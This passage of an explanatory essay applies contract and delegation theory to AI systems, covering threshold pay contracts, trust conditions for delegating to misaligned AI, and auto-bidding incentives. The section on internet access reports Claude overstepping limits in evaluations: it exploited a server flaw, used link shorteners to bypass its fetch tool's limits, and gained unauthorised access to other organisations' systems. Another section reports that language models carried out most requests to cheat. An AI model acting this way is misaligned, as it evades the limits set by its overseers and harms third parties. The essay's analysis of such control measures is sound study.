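so the prize must be about \$11,100. Saig and colleagues prove that no other contract gets the provider to buy the data with a lower maximum payment, which is what matters to a client with a fixed budget. In general, the prize is the extra cost of good work divided by the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and poor work give to any set of scores.

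The result is equivalent to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics about the best way to choose between two explanations of data. The lemma's test accepts the explanation that makes the observed result more likely, and no other test has a smaller sum of the two error probabilities. Here the errors are refusing to pay a provider who bought the data (0.264) and paying one who did not (0.376). Their sum is 0.64, which equals $1 - 4000/B$. The hospital therefore needs to offer a smaller prize when it is better at telling good work from poor.

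| Number of test cases | Score needed | Chance of the prize with extra data | Chance without it | Prize (dollars) | Average payment (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 38% | 11,100 | 8,170 |
| 50 | 43 | 88% | 19% | 5,820 | 5,110 |
| 100 | 86 | 93% | 8% | 4,720 | 4,380 |

A payment proportional to accuracy would be far more expensive. The extra data raises accuracy by only 10 points, so the hospital would have to offer \$40,000 for a perfect score. It would pay \$36,000 on average, however many cases it tested. As with the contract checker's reward, most of the money would reward accuracy that needed no extra effort.

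The contract with the lowest maximum payment does not always have the lowest average payment. If the hospital paid only for a perfect score on ten test cases, the prize would rise to \$16,600, but the average payment would fall to \$5,780. *Midterm Review* (2026) shows in a related model that a threshold contract is still at least as good as any other for a client who cares about the average cost and also has a limit on any single payment.

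A provider usually has more than two levels of effort to choose from. Saig and colleagues show that a threshold is still best if higher scores always indicate more training data and each increase in spending adds less to the chance of passing. In their calculations with published records of how accuracy grows with data, a threshold was best in more than 85% of cases. The price depends on more than the provider's costs. Two training methods needed the same amount of data to reach 94% accuracy, but one required a much larger budget because its test scores made it harder to distinguish good work from slightly cheaper work.

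### Setting the bar too high

The hospital has to predict how accurate the classifier will be if the provider does good work. Suppose it tests 100 cases and wrongly believes that the extra data would raise accuracy to 95%. The formula then gives a prize of about \$4,070 for at least 89 correct answers. But the data actually raises accuracy from 80% to only 90%, so buying it raises the provider's chance of winning the prize from 1% to 70%. This adds about \$2,800 to the expected payment, but the data costs \$4,000, so the provider does not buy it.

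An underestimate does less harm. If the hospital expects 87%, it offers about \$6,070 for 84 correct answers. The provider buys the data, but the hospital pays about \$1,600 more than necessary on average. Saig and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations, where even a slight overestimate led the provider to use the smallest dataset available.

Clients can also learn from experience how much to offer. In a simulation by Sreenivas and Larson, a client tried 21 different shares of the value to offer a seller of language-model output. After 3,000 rounds, the client settled on a share close to the theoretical best. The simulated seller was a program trained to maximise its own payoff and did not change during the trial, so real sellers may be harder to learn about.

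Testing also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes contracts that let the client decide step by step whether to pay for another inspection. For example, a hospital could test ten cases first and test more only if the results leave real doubt.

### Trusting a system with every decision

All these contracts influence the builder, who wants money. If the system itself has different aims, the principal has to decide what to let it do. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when someone should hand decisions to a system without knowing its beliefs and values for certain.

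They define a decision problem as a set of options whose payoffs depend on the state. To hand over every decision, the principal must expect the system's choice to be at least as good as her own in every such problem. If the system shares her values, this is equivalent to a condition called total trust:

$$E_\pi[X \mid E(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

Here $X$ is any quantity, $t$ is any number, $E(X)$ is the system's expectation of $X$, and $E_\pi$ is the principal's own expectation. If she learns only that the system's expectation of $X$ is at least $t$, then her own expectation of $X$ must also be at least $t$.

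If values may differ too, the condition becomes stricter. Whenever the principal would strictly prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the system believes and wants, the system must strictly prefer that action too.

The proof constructs a problem in which any disagreement between the principal and the system harms the principal. Suppose that after learning the system's beliefs and values, the principal would prefer action $a$ and the system would choose $b$. The problem is a choice between two plans that differ only if the system has those beliefs and values, in which case one leads to $a$ and the other to $b$. The system picks the plan that leads to $b$, so the principal would have done better by choosing for herself. The argument assumes that she might delegate choices between plans of this kind.

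An example from Herrmann and colleagues shows how demanding this is. A woman thinks the chance of rain is 50%. An AI forecasts either 60% or 40%, and she considers it far too cautious, because she is sure that it will rain if the AI forecasts 60% and stay dry if it forecasts 40%. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The AI, which shares her values, buys the ticket if its price is below the forecast. At a price of 0.5, she would gain nothing on average by deciding alone, but she expects the AI to buy only when it will rain, for an average gain of 0.25. Whatever the price, she loses nothing by letting the AI decide.

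Now suppose the ticket costs 0.9, but is valid and has to be paid for only if the AI forecasts 60%. She would buy it, because she expects to gain 0.1 half the time. The AI would refuse, because it values a 60% chance of 1 at only 0.6. So although they want exactly the same thing, she should let the AI buy ordinary tickets but not make every decision.

### Handing over one kind of decision

A principal can benefit from delegating a single kind of decision to an AI whose values differ from hers. Suppose training has left the AI valuing every ordinary ticket at $\beta$ more than it is worth to her. The AI then buys at any price below $0.6+\beta$ or $0.4+\beta$, depending on its forecast.

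If $\beta$ is at most 0.1, she still does not lose by delegating at any price. If $\beta$ is 0.15, she loses at some prices. At 0.52, for example, the AI buys regardless of its forecast, and she loses 0.02 on average. But if all prices between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the AI earns her 0.159 per offer, compared with 0.125 if she decides alone. Delegating leaves her worse off on average only when $\beta$ exceeds 0.3. Similarly, the hiring manager who always wanted five people too many was useful because the benefit of the manager's knowledge outweighed the harm from the bias.

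A system may also have access to opportunities that the principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another of their examples, a person comes across three kinds of boxes equally often, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last kind closed and earns 0.67 per box. An agent with the same beliefs and values also comes across boxes with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5, and earns 1.90 per box. She would gain from delegating as long as the agent kept less than 1.23 per box for itself.

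Greater reach can also do harm. Suppose there is a sixth kind of box that lowers her payoff by 10 but that the agent likes to open. Her average payoff then falls to −0.08, and she would do better alone. If she can forbid the agent to open that kind, her payoff rises to 1.58, even though the agent's values have not changed.

She could also find out by trial whether delegation is worthwhile. Herrmann and colleagues point out that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because the harm from a single bad outcome may outweigh the value of what she learns.

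### Which parts of delegation theory carry over

The ban on the sixth box defines a delegation set. For an AI system, such a set works as the theory predicts if the system chooses predictably from the permitted actions and cannot take any others. The formulas for the best cap then apply, with $b$ as the gap between what the system aims for and what the principal wants. Rules designed for an unknown bias also apply, provided the principal can put an upper limit on that bias.

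If the system cannot choose outside the permitted set but chooses unpredictably within it, the best cap may change, but the set still limits the damage. For example, an AI system might replace the manager who could hire between eight and twelve people when the algorithm predicted a need for six to fourteen. If the prediction is right, the system's error is at most six hires. If it could choose any number from zero to twenty, the error could be fourteen.

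Rules that leave a gap in the permitted choices are less dependable than caps. The earlier rule "up to five, or exactly twelve" relied on the manager finding twelve too many when the firm needed five. If a system sometimes picks twelve anyway, it overstaffs the branch by seven. A cap below twelve would rule out that choice.

The parts of the theory about pay, such as limited liability and rents, still apply to the system's provider but have no obvious counterpart for the system itself.

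### A limit on internet access

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic narrowed the set of actions open to its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

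The link shorteners show how a delegation set can fail. The fetch tool's limits were meant to restrict what Claude could reach, but a shortened link opened another route. Cutting off web access removes all such routes, so no one has to predict which one a model will find. But it also prevents harmless uses of the web, and tests without live access reveal less about how a model behaves on real websites.

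Telling a system about a limit does not enforce it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

### If the system has no stable aims

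Delegation theory assumes that an agent always picks the option it likes best, but AI systems often do not. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may have inconsistent preferences or choose differently in different contexts. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, who propose contracts for AI agents, likewise accept that these agents' responses to incentives are less clear than people's and depend on how the agents are trained.

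This objection is serious for contracts with the system itself. The hospital's prize works because the provider compares \$4,000 with a better chance of being paid. If a system ignores the prize, or weighs it differently each time someone rewords the request, the hospital has no basis for calculating the prize. The objection also weakens any claim that a particular cap is the best one, because supporting that claim requires knowing how the system will choose.

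A limit on actions needs weaker assumptions. Suppose a system's hiring target is usually two above the firm's, on a scale from zero to twenty, but one time in ten the system picks at random from the permitted numbers. For a consistent manager with the same bias, the best limit was a cap of eighteen with no floor. The system's erratic behaviour makes tighter limits worthwhile, and the best are a floor of about three and a cap of about seventeen. They reduce the expected loss to 0.0207, from 0.0251 if the system may choose any number from zero to twenty.

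However, relying on limits instead of assumptions about the system's aims requires more confidence that the limits can be enforced. A manager who exceeds a hiring cap shows up in the payroll, and the firm can undo the decision or dismiss the manager. A system that finds a way around a limit may act before anyone notices, and a more capable system is likely to find more ways around. Limits also don't prevent harm from permitted actions. A credit model restricted to assigning scores can still assign them in the lender's interest, so a regulator would still need to audit it.

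## Reporting to an algorithm that acts on one's behalf

When software acts for a person in a mechanism, as the AI assistant did for the job applicant, there must be an incentive to be honest both when the software deals with the mechanism and when the person deals with the software.

Suppose a person whose true situation is $\theta$ tells the software $r$. The software sends the message $m(r)$, and the mechanism turns this into the outcome $g(m(r))$. The person has no reason to lie if, for every $r$,

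$$U(g(m(\theta)),\theta) \ge U(g(m(r)),\theta)$$

If the software passes on the person's report unchanged, the incentive constraint is the ordinary one. Otherwise, the person's best report also depends on the software's rule $m$ and, if rivals use software too, on how their programs react.

### A prediction rule that drops small effects

A person can benefit from lying even without rivals or a conflict of aims. *On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022) studies a statistical procedure that chooses an action for a person based on the traits they disclose. The procedure uses other people's data to estimate how each trait changes the ideal action. Many such procedures leave out traits whose estimated effects are small, because small effects in limited data are often due to chance.

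Suppose a music service chooses the percentage of rock in a playlist. A listener who doesn't follow a rock station and likes neither jazz nor dance music wants 50%. Following a rock station raises the ideal percentage by 11 points, while liking jazz and liking dance music each lower it by 9. All eight combinations of these traits are equally common. The service has measured the effects exactly, but it ignores any effect smaller than 10 points.

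The service therefore asks about all three traits but uses only the answer about the rock station. For the other two, it applies their average combined effect of −9 percentage points to everyone, because half of all listeners like jazz and half like dance music. Its playlists contain 41% rock for people who don't report following the station and 52% for those who do. A listener with none of the traits wants 50% but gets 41% by being honest, so they do better to claim they follow the station and get 52%. A listener with all three traits wants 43%, so they do better to hide that they follow the station and get 41%. The other six kinds of listener do best to be honest.

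The service and the listener want the same playlist, so the listener's incentive to lie comes entirely from the procedure. An ordinary regression, which keeps every trait, would predict perfectly here. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that it gives the listener no reason to lie even when the data contain random errors, provided the sample has the same number of people with each combination of traits.

When measurements are exact, lying can benefit a person only if there are at least three traits. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) shows that one trait can be enough when measurements contain errors. Suppose a trait adds 1 to the ideal action, and the service has observed one person with the trait and one without. Each observation is 1 too low three quarters of the time and 3 too high otherwise. The service uses the trait only if the observations differ by at least 4.

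The service uses the trait only when the observation with the trait is 3 too high and the other is 1 too low, which makes it estimate an effect of 5. A person with the trait would then get an action 3 above their ideal by admitting it and 2 below by denying it. In every other case the service ignores the trait and the report makes no difference, so denying the trait is better overall. The problem's name refers to the winner's curse, in which an auction's winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

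The curse disappears in the one-trait model if errors are symmetric, but a larger sample does not always remove it. *Should Humans Lie to Machines?* (2024) gives conditions under which Lasso, a popular method that drops and shrinks small effects, gives people no reason to lie when the sample is very large. Surprisingly, the penalty that makes Lasso drop traits must stay above a threshold.

A person can benefit from lying only if they know something about how their traits affect their ideal percentage. A listener who thinks each trait is equally likely to raise or lower it, independently of the others, should be honest. But a listener who expects every trait to move it in the same direction by a similar amount can benefit from lying if they have very few of the traits or nearly all of them. For example, a web user with only a few cookies, the small files that record visits to websites, may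 get better recommendations by deleting them. Most people could not work out when to lie, but Eliaz and Spiegler point out that firms could sell them advice, as consultants already do for search rankings.

### Bidding through software that learns

When rivals also use software, a false report can change how their software behaves. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, study users who each tell a program what an item is worth to them. The programs then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. After each auction, a program puts more weight on bids that would have earned more, given the other programs' bids. In the long run, it earns about as much as the best fixed bid would have earned.

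In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding directly should bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose Ana values the item at 0.4 and Ben values it at 0.5. If both bid directly and honestly, Ben wins and pays 0.4. If both report honestly to the programs that bid for them, Ben still wins almost every time.

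Now Ana tells her program that the item is worth 1. The program soon settles on bids above 0.5 and wins every auction. Ben's program earns zero whatever it bids, so its learning rule no longer favours high bids over low ones. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, and in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation they average about 0.27. Ana pays this average and gains about 0.13 per auction. If she had outbid a person who always bid 0.5, she would have lost 0.1 each time.

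The seller gets 0.27 instead of the 0.40 from direct bidding, and the item goes to the person who values it less. Ben could exaggerate too, so the game between the users has many equilibria. In each equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible, and the other reports any value below a limit that is less than twice the first user's true value.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. People bidding directly should bid less than the item is worth to them, but people bidding through programs should tell the programs what it is truly worth to them. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben, and both report truthfully. If Ben's program won at 0.3, Ana's program could have profited by bidding 0.35, so its bids would rise. The price therefore settles near 0.4, the lower of the two values, and Ben wins. If Ana instead reported 1, her program would win at about 0.5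 and she would lose 0.1 per auction. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this result for two programs of a common type whose bids settle into a stable pattern.

They expect the seller's losses in second-price auctions to be smaller when there are many bidders. But *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that the seller's revenue could fall to zero if the programs can pay each other. A seller can make honesty nearly optimal again by sometimes using a different truthful rule, according to *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024). For example, the seller could occasionally pick a bidder at random, draw a random price and sell to that bidder if their bid is above the price. Ben's program would then earn more from bidding 0.5 than from bidding 0.1, so it would learn to bid 0.5.

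### Submitting a budget instead of a bid

*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) reports that automated bidding is now standard in online advertising. Advertisers usually give the software a budget or a target, such as a maximum average cost per sale, rather than telling it what a single click is worth. The software then bids to get as much value as it can within that limit.

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that an advertiser can gain by understating its budget. In the paper's example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete for four search queries, each sold in its own second-price auction. Each advertiser's bidding program sets its bids by multiplying all of the advertiser's values by one number.

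| Query | Value to first advertiser | Value to second advertiser | Bids if the first reports 20 | Bids if the first reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.47 and 0.91 | 2.1 and 0.22 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 28 and 18.2 | 40 and 4.35 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 21 and 22.75 | 30 and 5.43 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 14 and 91 | 20 and 21.7 |

With the honest report, the first advertiser wins queries 1 and 2, worth 42.1, and pays 19.11. Winning query 3 as well would cost it 41.86 in total, more than its budget. The second advertiser pays 35 for the other two queries and cannot afford a third. Neither program can do better, so this is an equilibrium.

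If the first advertiser reports 10, it can win queries 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, for a total of 10. Its program now bids higher, which raises the prices its rival faces. The second advertiser pays 20 for query 4 and would have to pay another 30 for query 3, for a total just above its budget. Its program therefore has to bid low enough to lose query 3, and those low bids set the prices the first advertiser pays.

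The first advertiser gains from lying only if the lie moves the bidding from a worse equilibrium to a better one. Alimohammadi and colleagues say that no other allocation is possible after the low report, but their equilibrium conditions also allow multipliers of 0.54 and 1.1, at which the first advertiser wins only query 1. An honest report of 20 can also lead to the better outcome, with the first three queries costing just under 20.

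Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, criticise the definition of honesty behind this result for the same reason. The definition requires the worst outcome of an honest report to be at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. They instead compare the worst outcome of honesty with the worst outcome of a lie, and the best with the best. On either comparison, an advertiser in a second-price auction gains nothing by understating its target cost per sale. For any equilibrium under the true target, they construct one under a lower target in which the advertiser wins the same queries or fewer. Their result does not cover budgets, and when programs must multiply all values by the same number, they prove it only for two advertisers.

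Alimohammadi and colleagues find that, by the stricter definition, first-price auctions can also reward false budgets and targets when the programs choose the best bid for each query. Honesty is best if the programs must use a single multiplier, but advertisers might then gain by splitting one campaign into several. Advertisers have less incentive to lie when they value the same queries highly and so compete strongly for all of them.

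### Why the revelation principle still holds

The second-price auction is truthful for people who submit their own bids and want the largest profit. Advertisers who submit budgets and want as much value as possible are in a different game, whose rules include the bidding programs. The revelation principle implies that some truthful mechanism reproduces any given equilibrium of this larger game, but the existing programs and auctions need not be that mechanism.

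A designer could build a program to which advertisers report their true budgets, just as the mediator did for the seller who always claimed 80. If an advertiser with a budget of 20 reports 10 to the old program in equilibrium, the new program would receive a report of 20 and bid as the old one did after a report of 10.

The designer has to know the equilibrium to do this. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* cites research showing that the best equilibrium can be hard to compute even approximately, and that bidding programs may never settle into an equilibrium even when one exists. If a provider can't predict how the bidding will end, it can't promise clients that reporting honestly is best for them.

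### Changing a rival's behaviour by delegating

Ana gained because her program kept bidding above what the item was worth to her, and Ben's program adapted. Committing to such behaviour through a delegate can help in other kinds of competition too. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan give the example of two firms whose programs choose how much to produce. In a scaled version of their example, the market price is 120 minus the firms' total output, each firm's production cost is 60 per unit, and each firm tells its own program what its costs are.

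| Costs the firms report | Output of each firm | Price | True profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

A firm that understates its costs makes its program produce too much. The rival's program responds by producing less, which more than makes up for the lower price. But both firms have this incentive, so in equilibrium each reports a cost of 48 and earns less than if both had been honest.

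The advantage depends on the rival observing the first firm's program or its output. If the second firm can observe neither, it goes on producing 20. After a report of 45, the first firm's program produces 27.5, the price falls to 72.5, and the first firm earns 344 instead of 400. Honest reporting is therefore best in this example when the delegate is unobserved. But rivals do not need to see the instructions. Learning programs respond to past actions, so a delegate that acts on the same false report for long enough can influence them.

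### Cheating through a delegate

In all these examples, people lie whenever it benefits them. But many people dislike lying, and some mechanisms rely on this. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are less reluctant to lie when a machine does it for them.

Participants saw ten die rolls and earned the reported total in cents. An honest report of all ten rolls paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it, using one of three methods. One group gave the program explicit rules by choosing what it would report for each number from one to six. A second group chose a set of example reports to train it on, which could be honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. A third group gave it a vague goal by setting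 a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through training examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second experiment, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction was available, and their honesty rates were almost the same as those in the table.

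Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral discomfort with asking for a lie. To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write something like "if the roll is two, report six", whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to say how the program should earn it.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the dial. Six of its seven positions counted as at least partial cheating, so even a participant who wanted to favour profit only slightly counted as dishonest. This objection applies less to the gap between explicit rules and training examples, because one of the three example sets was fully honest. The stakes were also only 25 cents.

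Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human and for a language model. The participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, a similar share to that with explicit rules. In the die task, they did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of humans. In a similar task about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked humans to declare 85.0% of the income on average and machines 82.9%.

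The human and machine delegates differed much more in how they handled requests for full cheating. Humans carried out only about 25–40% of them, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting. General reminders about honesty worked less well, which is a problem for providers because they cannot foresee every task.

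Before AI, people also used human delegates to avoid responsibility. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people who had to share money through an agent tended to choose the agents who would give away the least. Participants likewise preferred dishonest delegates when Köbis and colleagues let them choose based on the delegates' past reports. But a human delegate may still refuse to lie, and a mechanism that relies on people's reluctance to lie loses this second check when the delegate is a program that complies.

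### Whether the software does what the user wants

A user who gives honest instructions can still get the wrong result if the software carries them out badly. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, using 4,500 runs with five AI models. Each model chose working hours for an imaginary worker from a list of options showing the hours, after-tax income, unmet needs and fatigue. In the main runs, the list also included a score for how well each option suited the worker.

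When the models were told simply to serve the worker and were given a score for each option, they chose the highest-scoring option in every run. This was an easy test, because they only had to find the largest number. They chose that option much less often when they were given the formula for the score instead, and hardly ever when they were given only the facts about each option. Those facts do not reveal how much a worker minds fatigue, so the last result does not mean that the models chose badly. But real users seldom have a formula for their preferences, let alone a score for every option. The runs also involved no human users, so they do not show how well people can put their preferences into words.

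In some runs, the model had a second objective that conflicted with the worker's. Claude still mostly chose the highest-scoring option. GLM mostly moved towards less work, GPT-mini towards more, and Qwen in both directions. Two workers with the same preferences and instructions could therefore end up with different hours if they use different models.

This also matters to the government that sets the worker's taxes. Economists normally assume that people choose their own hours well, so a slight change in hours barely affects welfare except through tax revenue. Zhang and colleagues show that this fails when software chooses the hours. Suppose a worker keeps 70 cents of an extra dollar of income but would need 90 cents to make up for the effort of earning it. The software has made them work too much, so if a tax increase leads it to cut their income by a dollar, the cut leaves them 20 cents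 better off. If 50 cents would make up for the effort, the same cut would leave them 20 cents worse off. The government observes the same income and the same response to the tax in both cases, so it cannot tell from tax records whether the change helped the worker.
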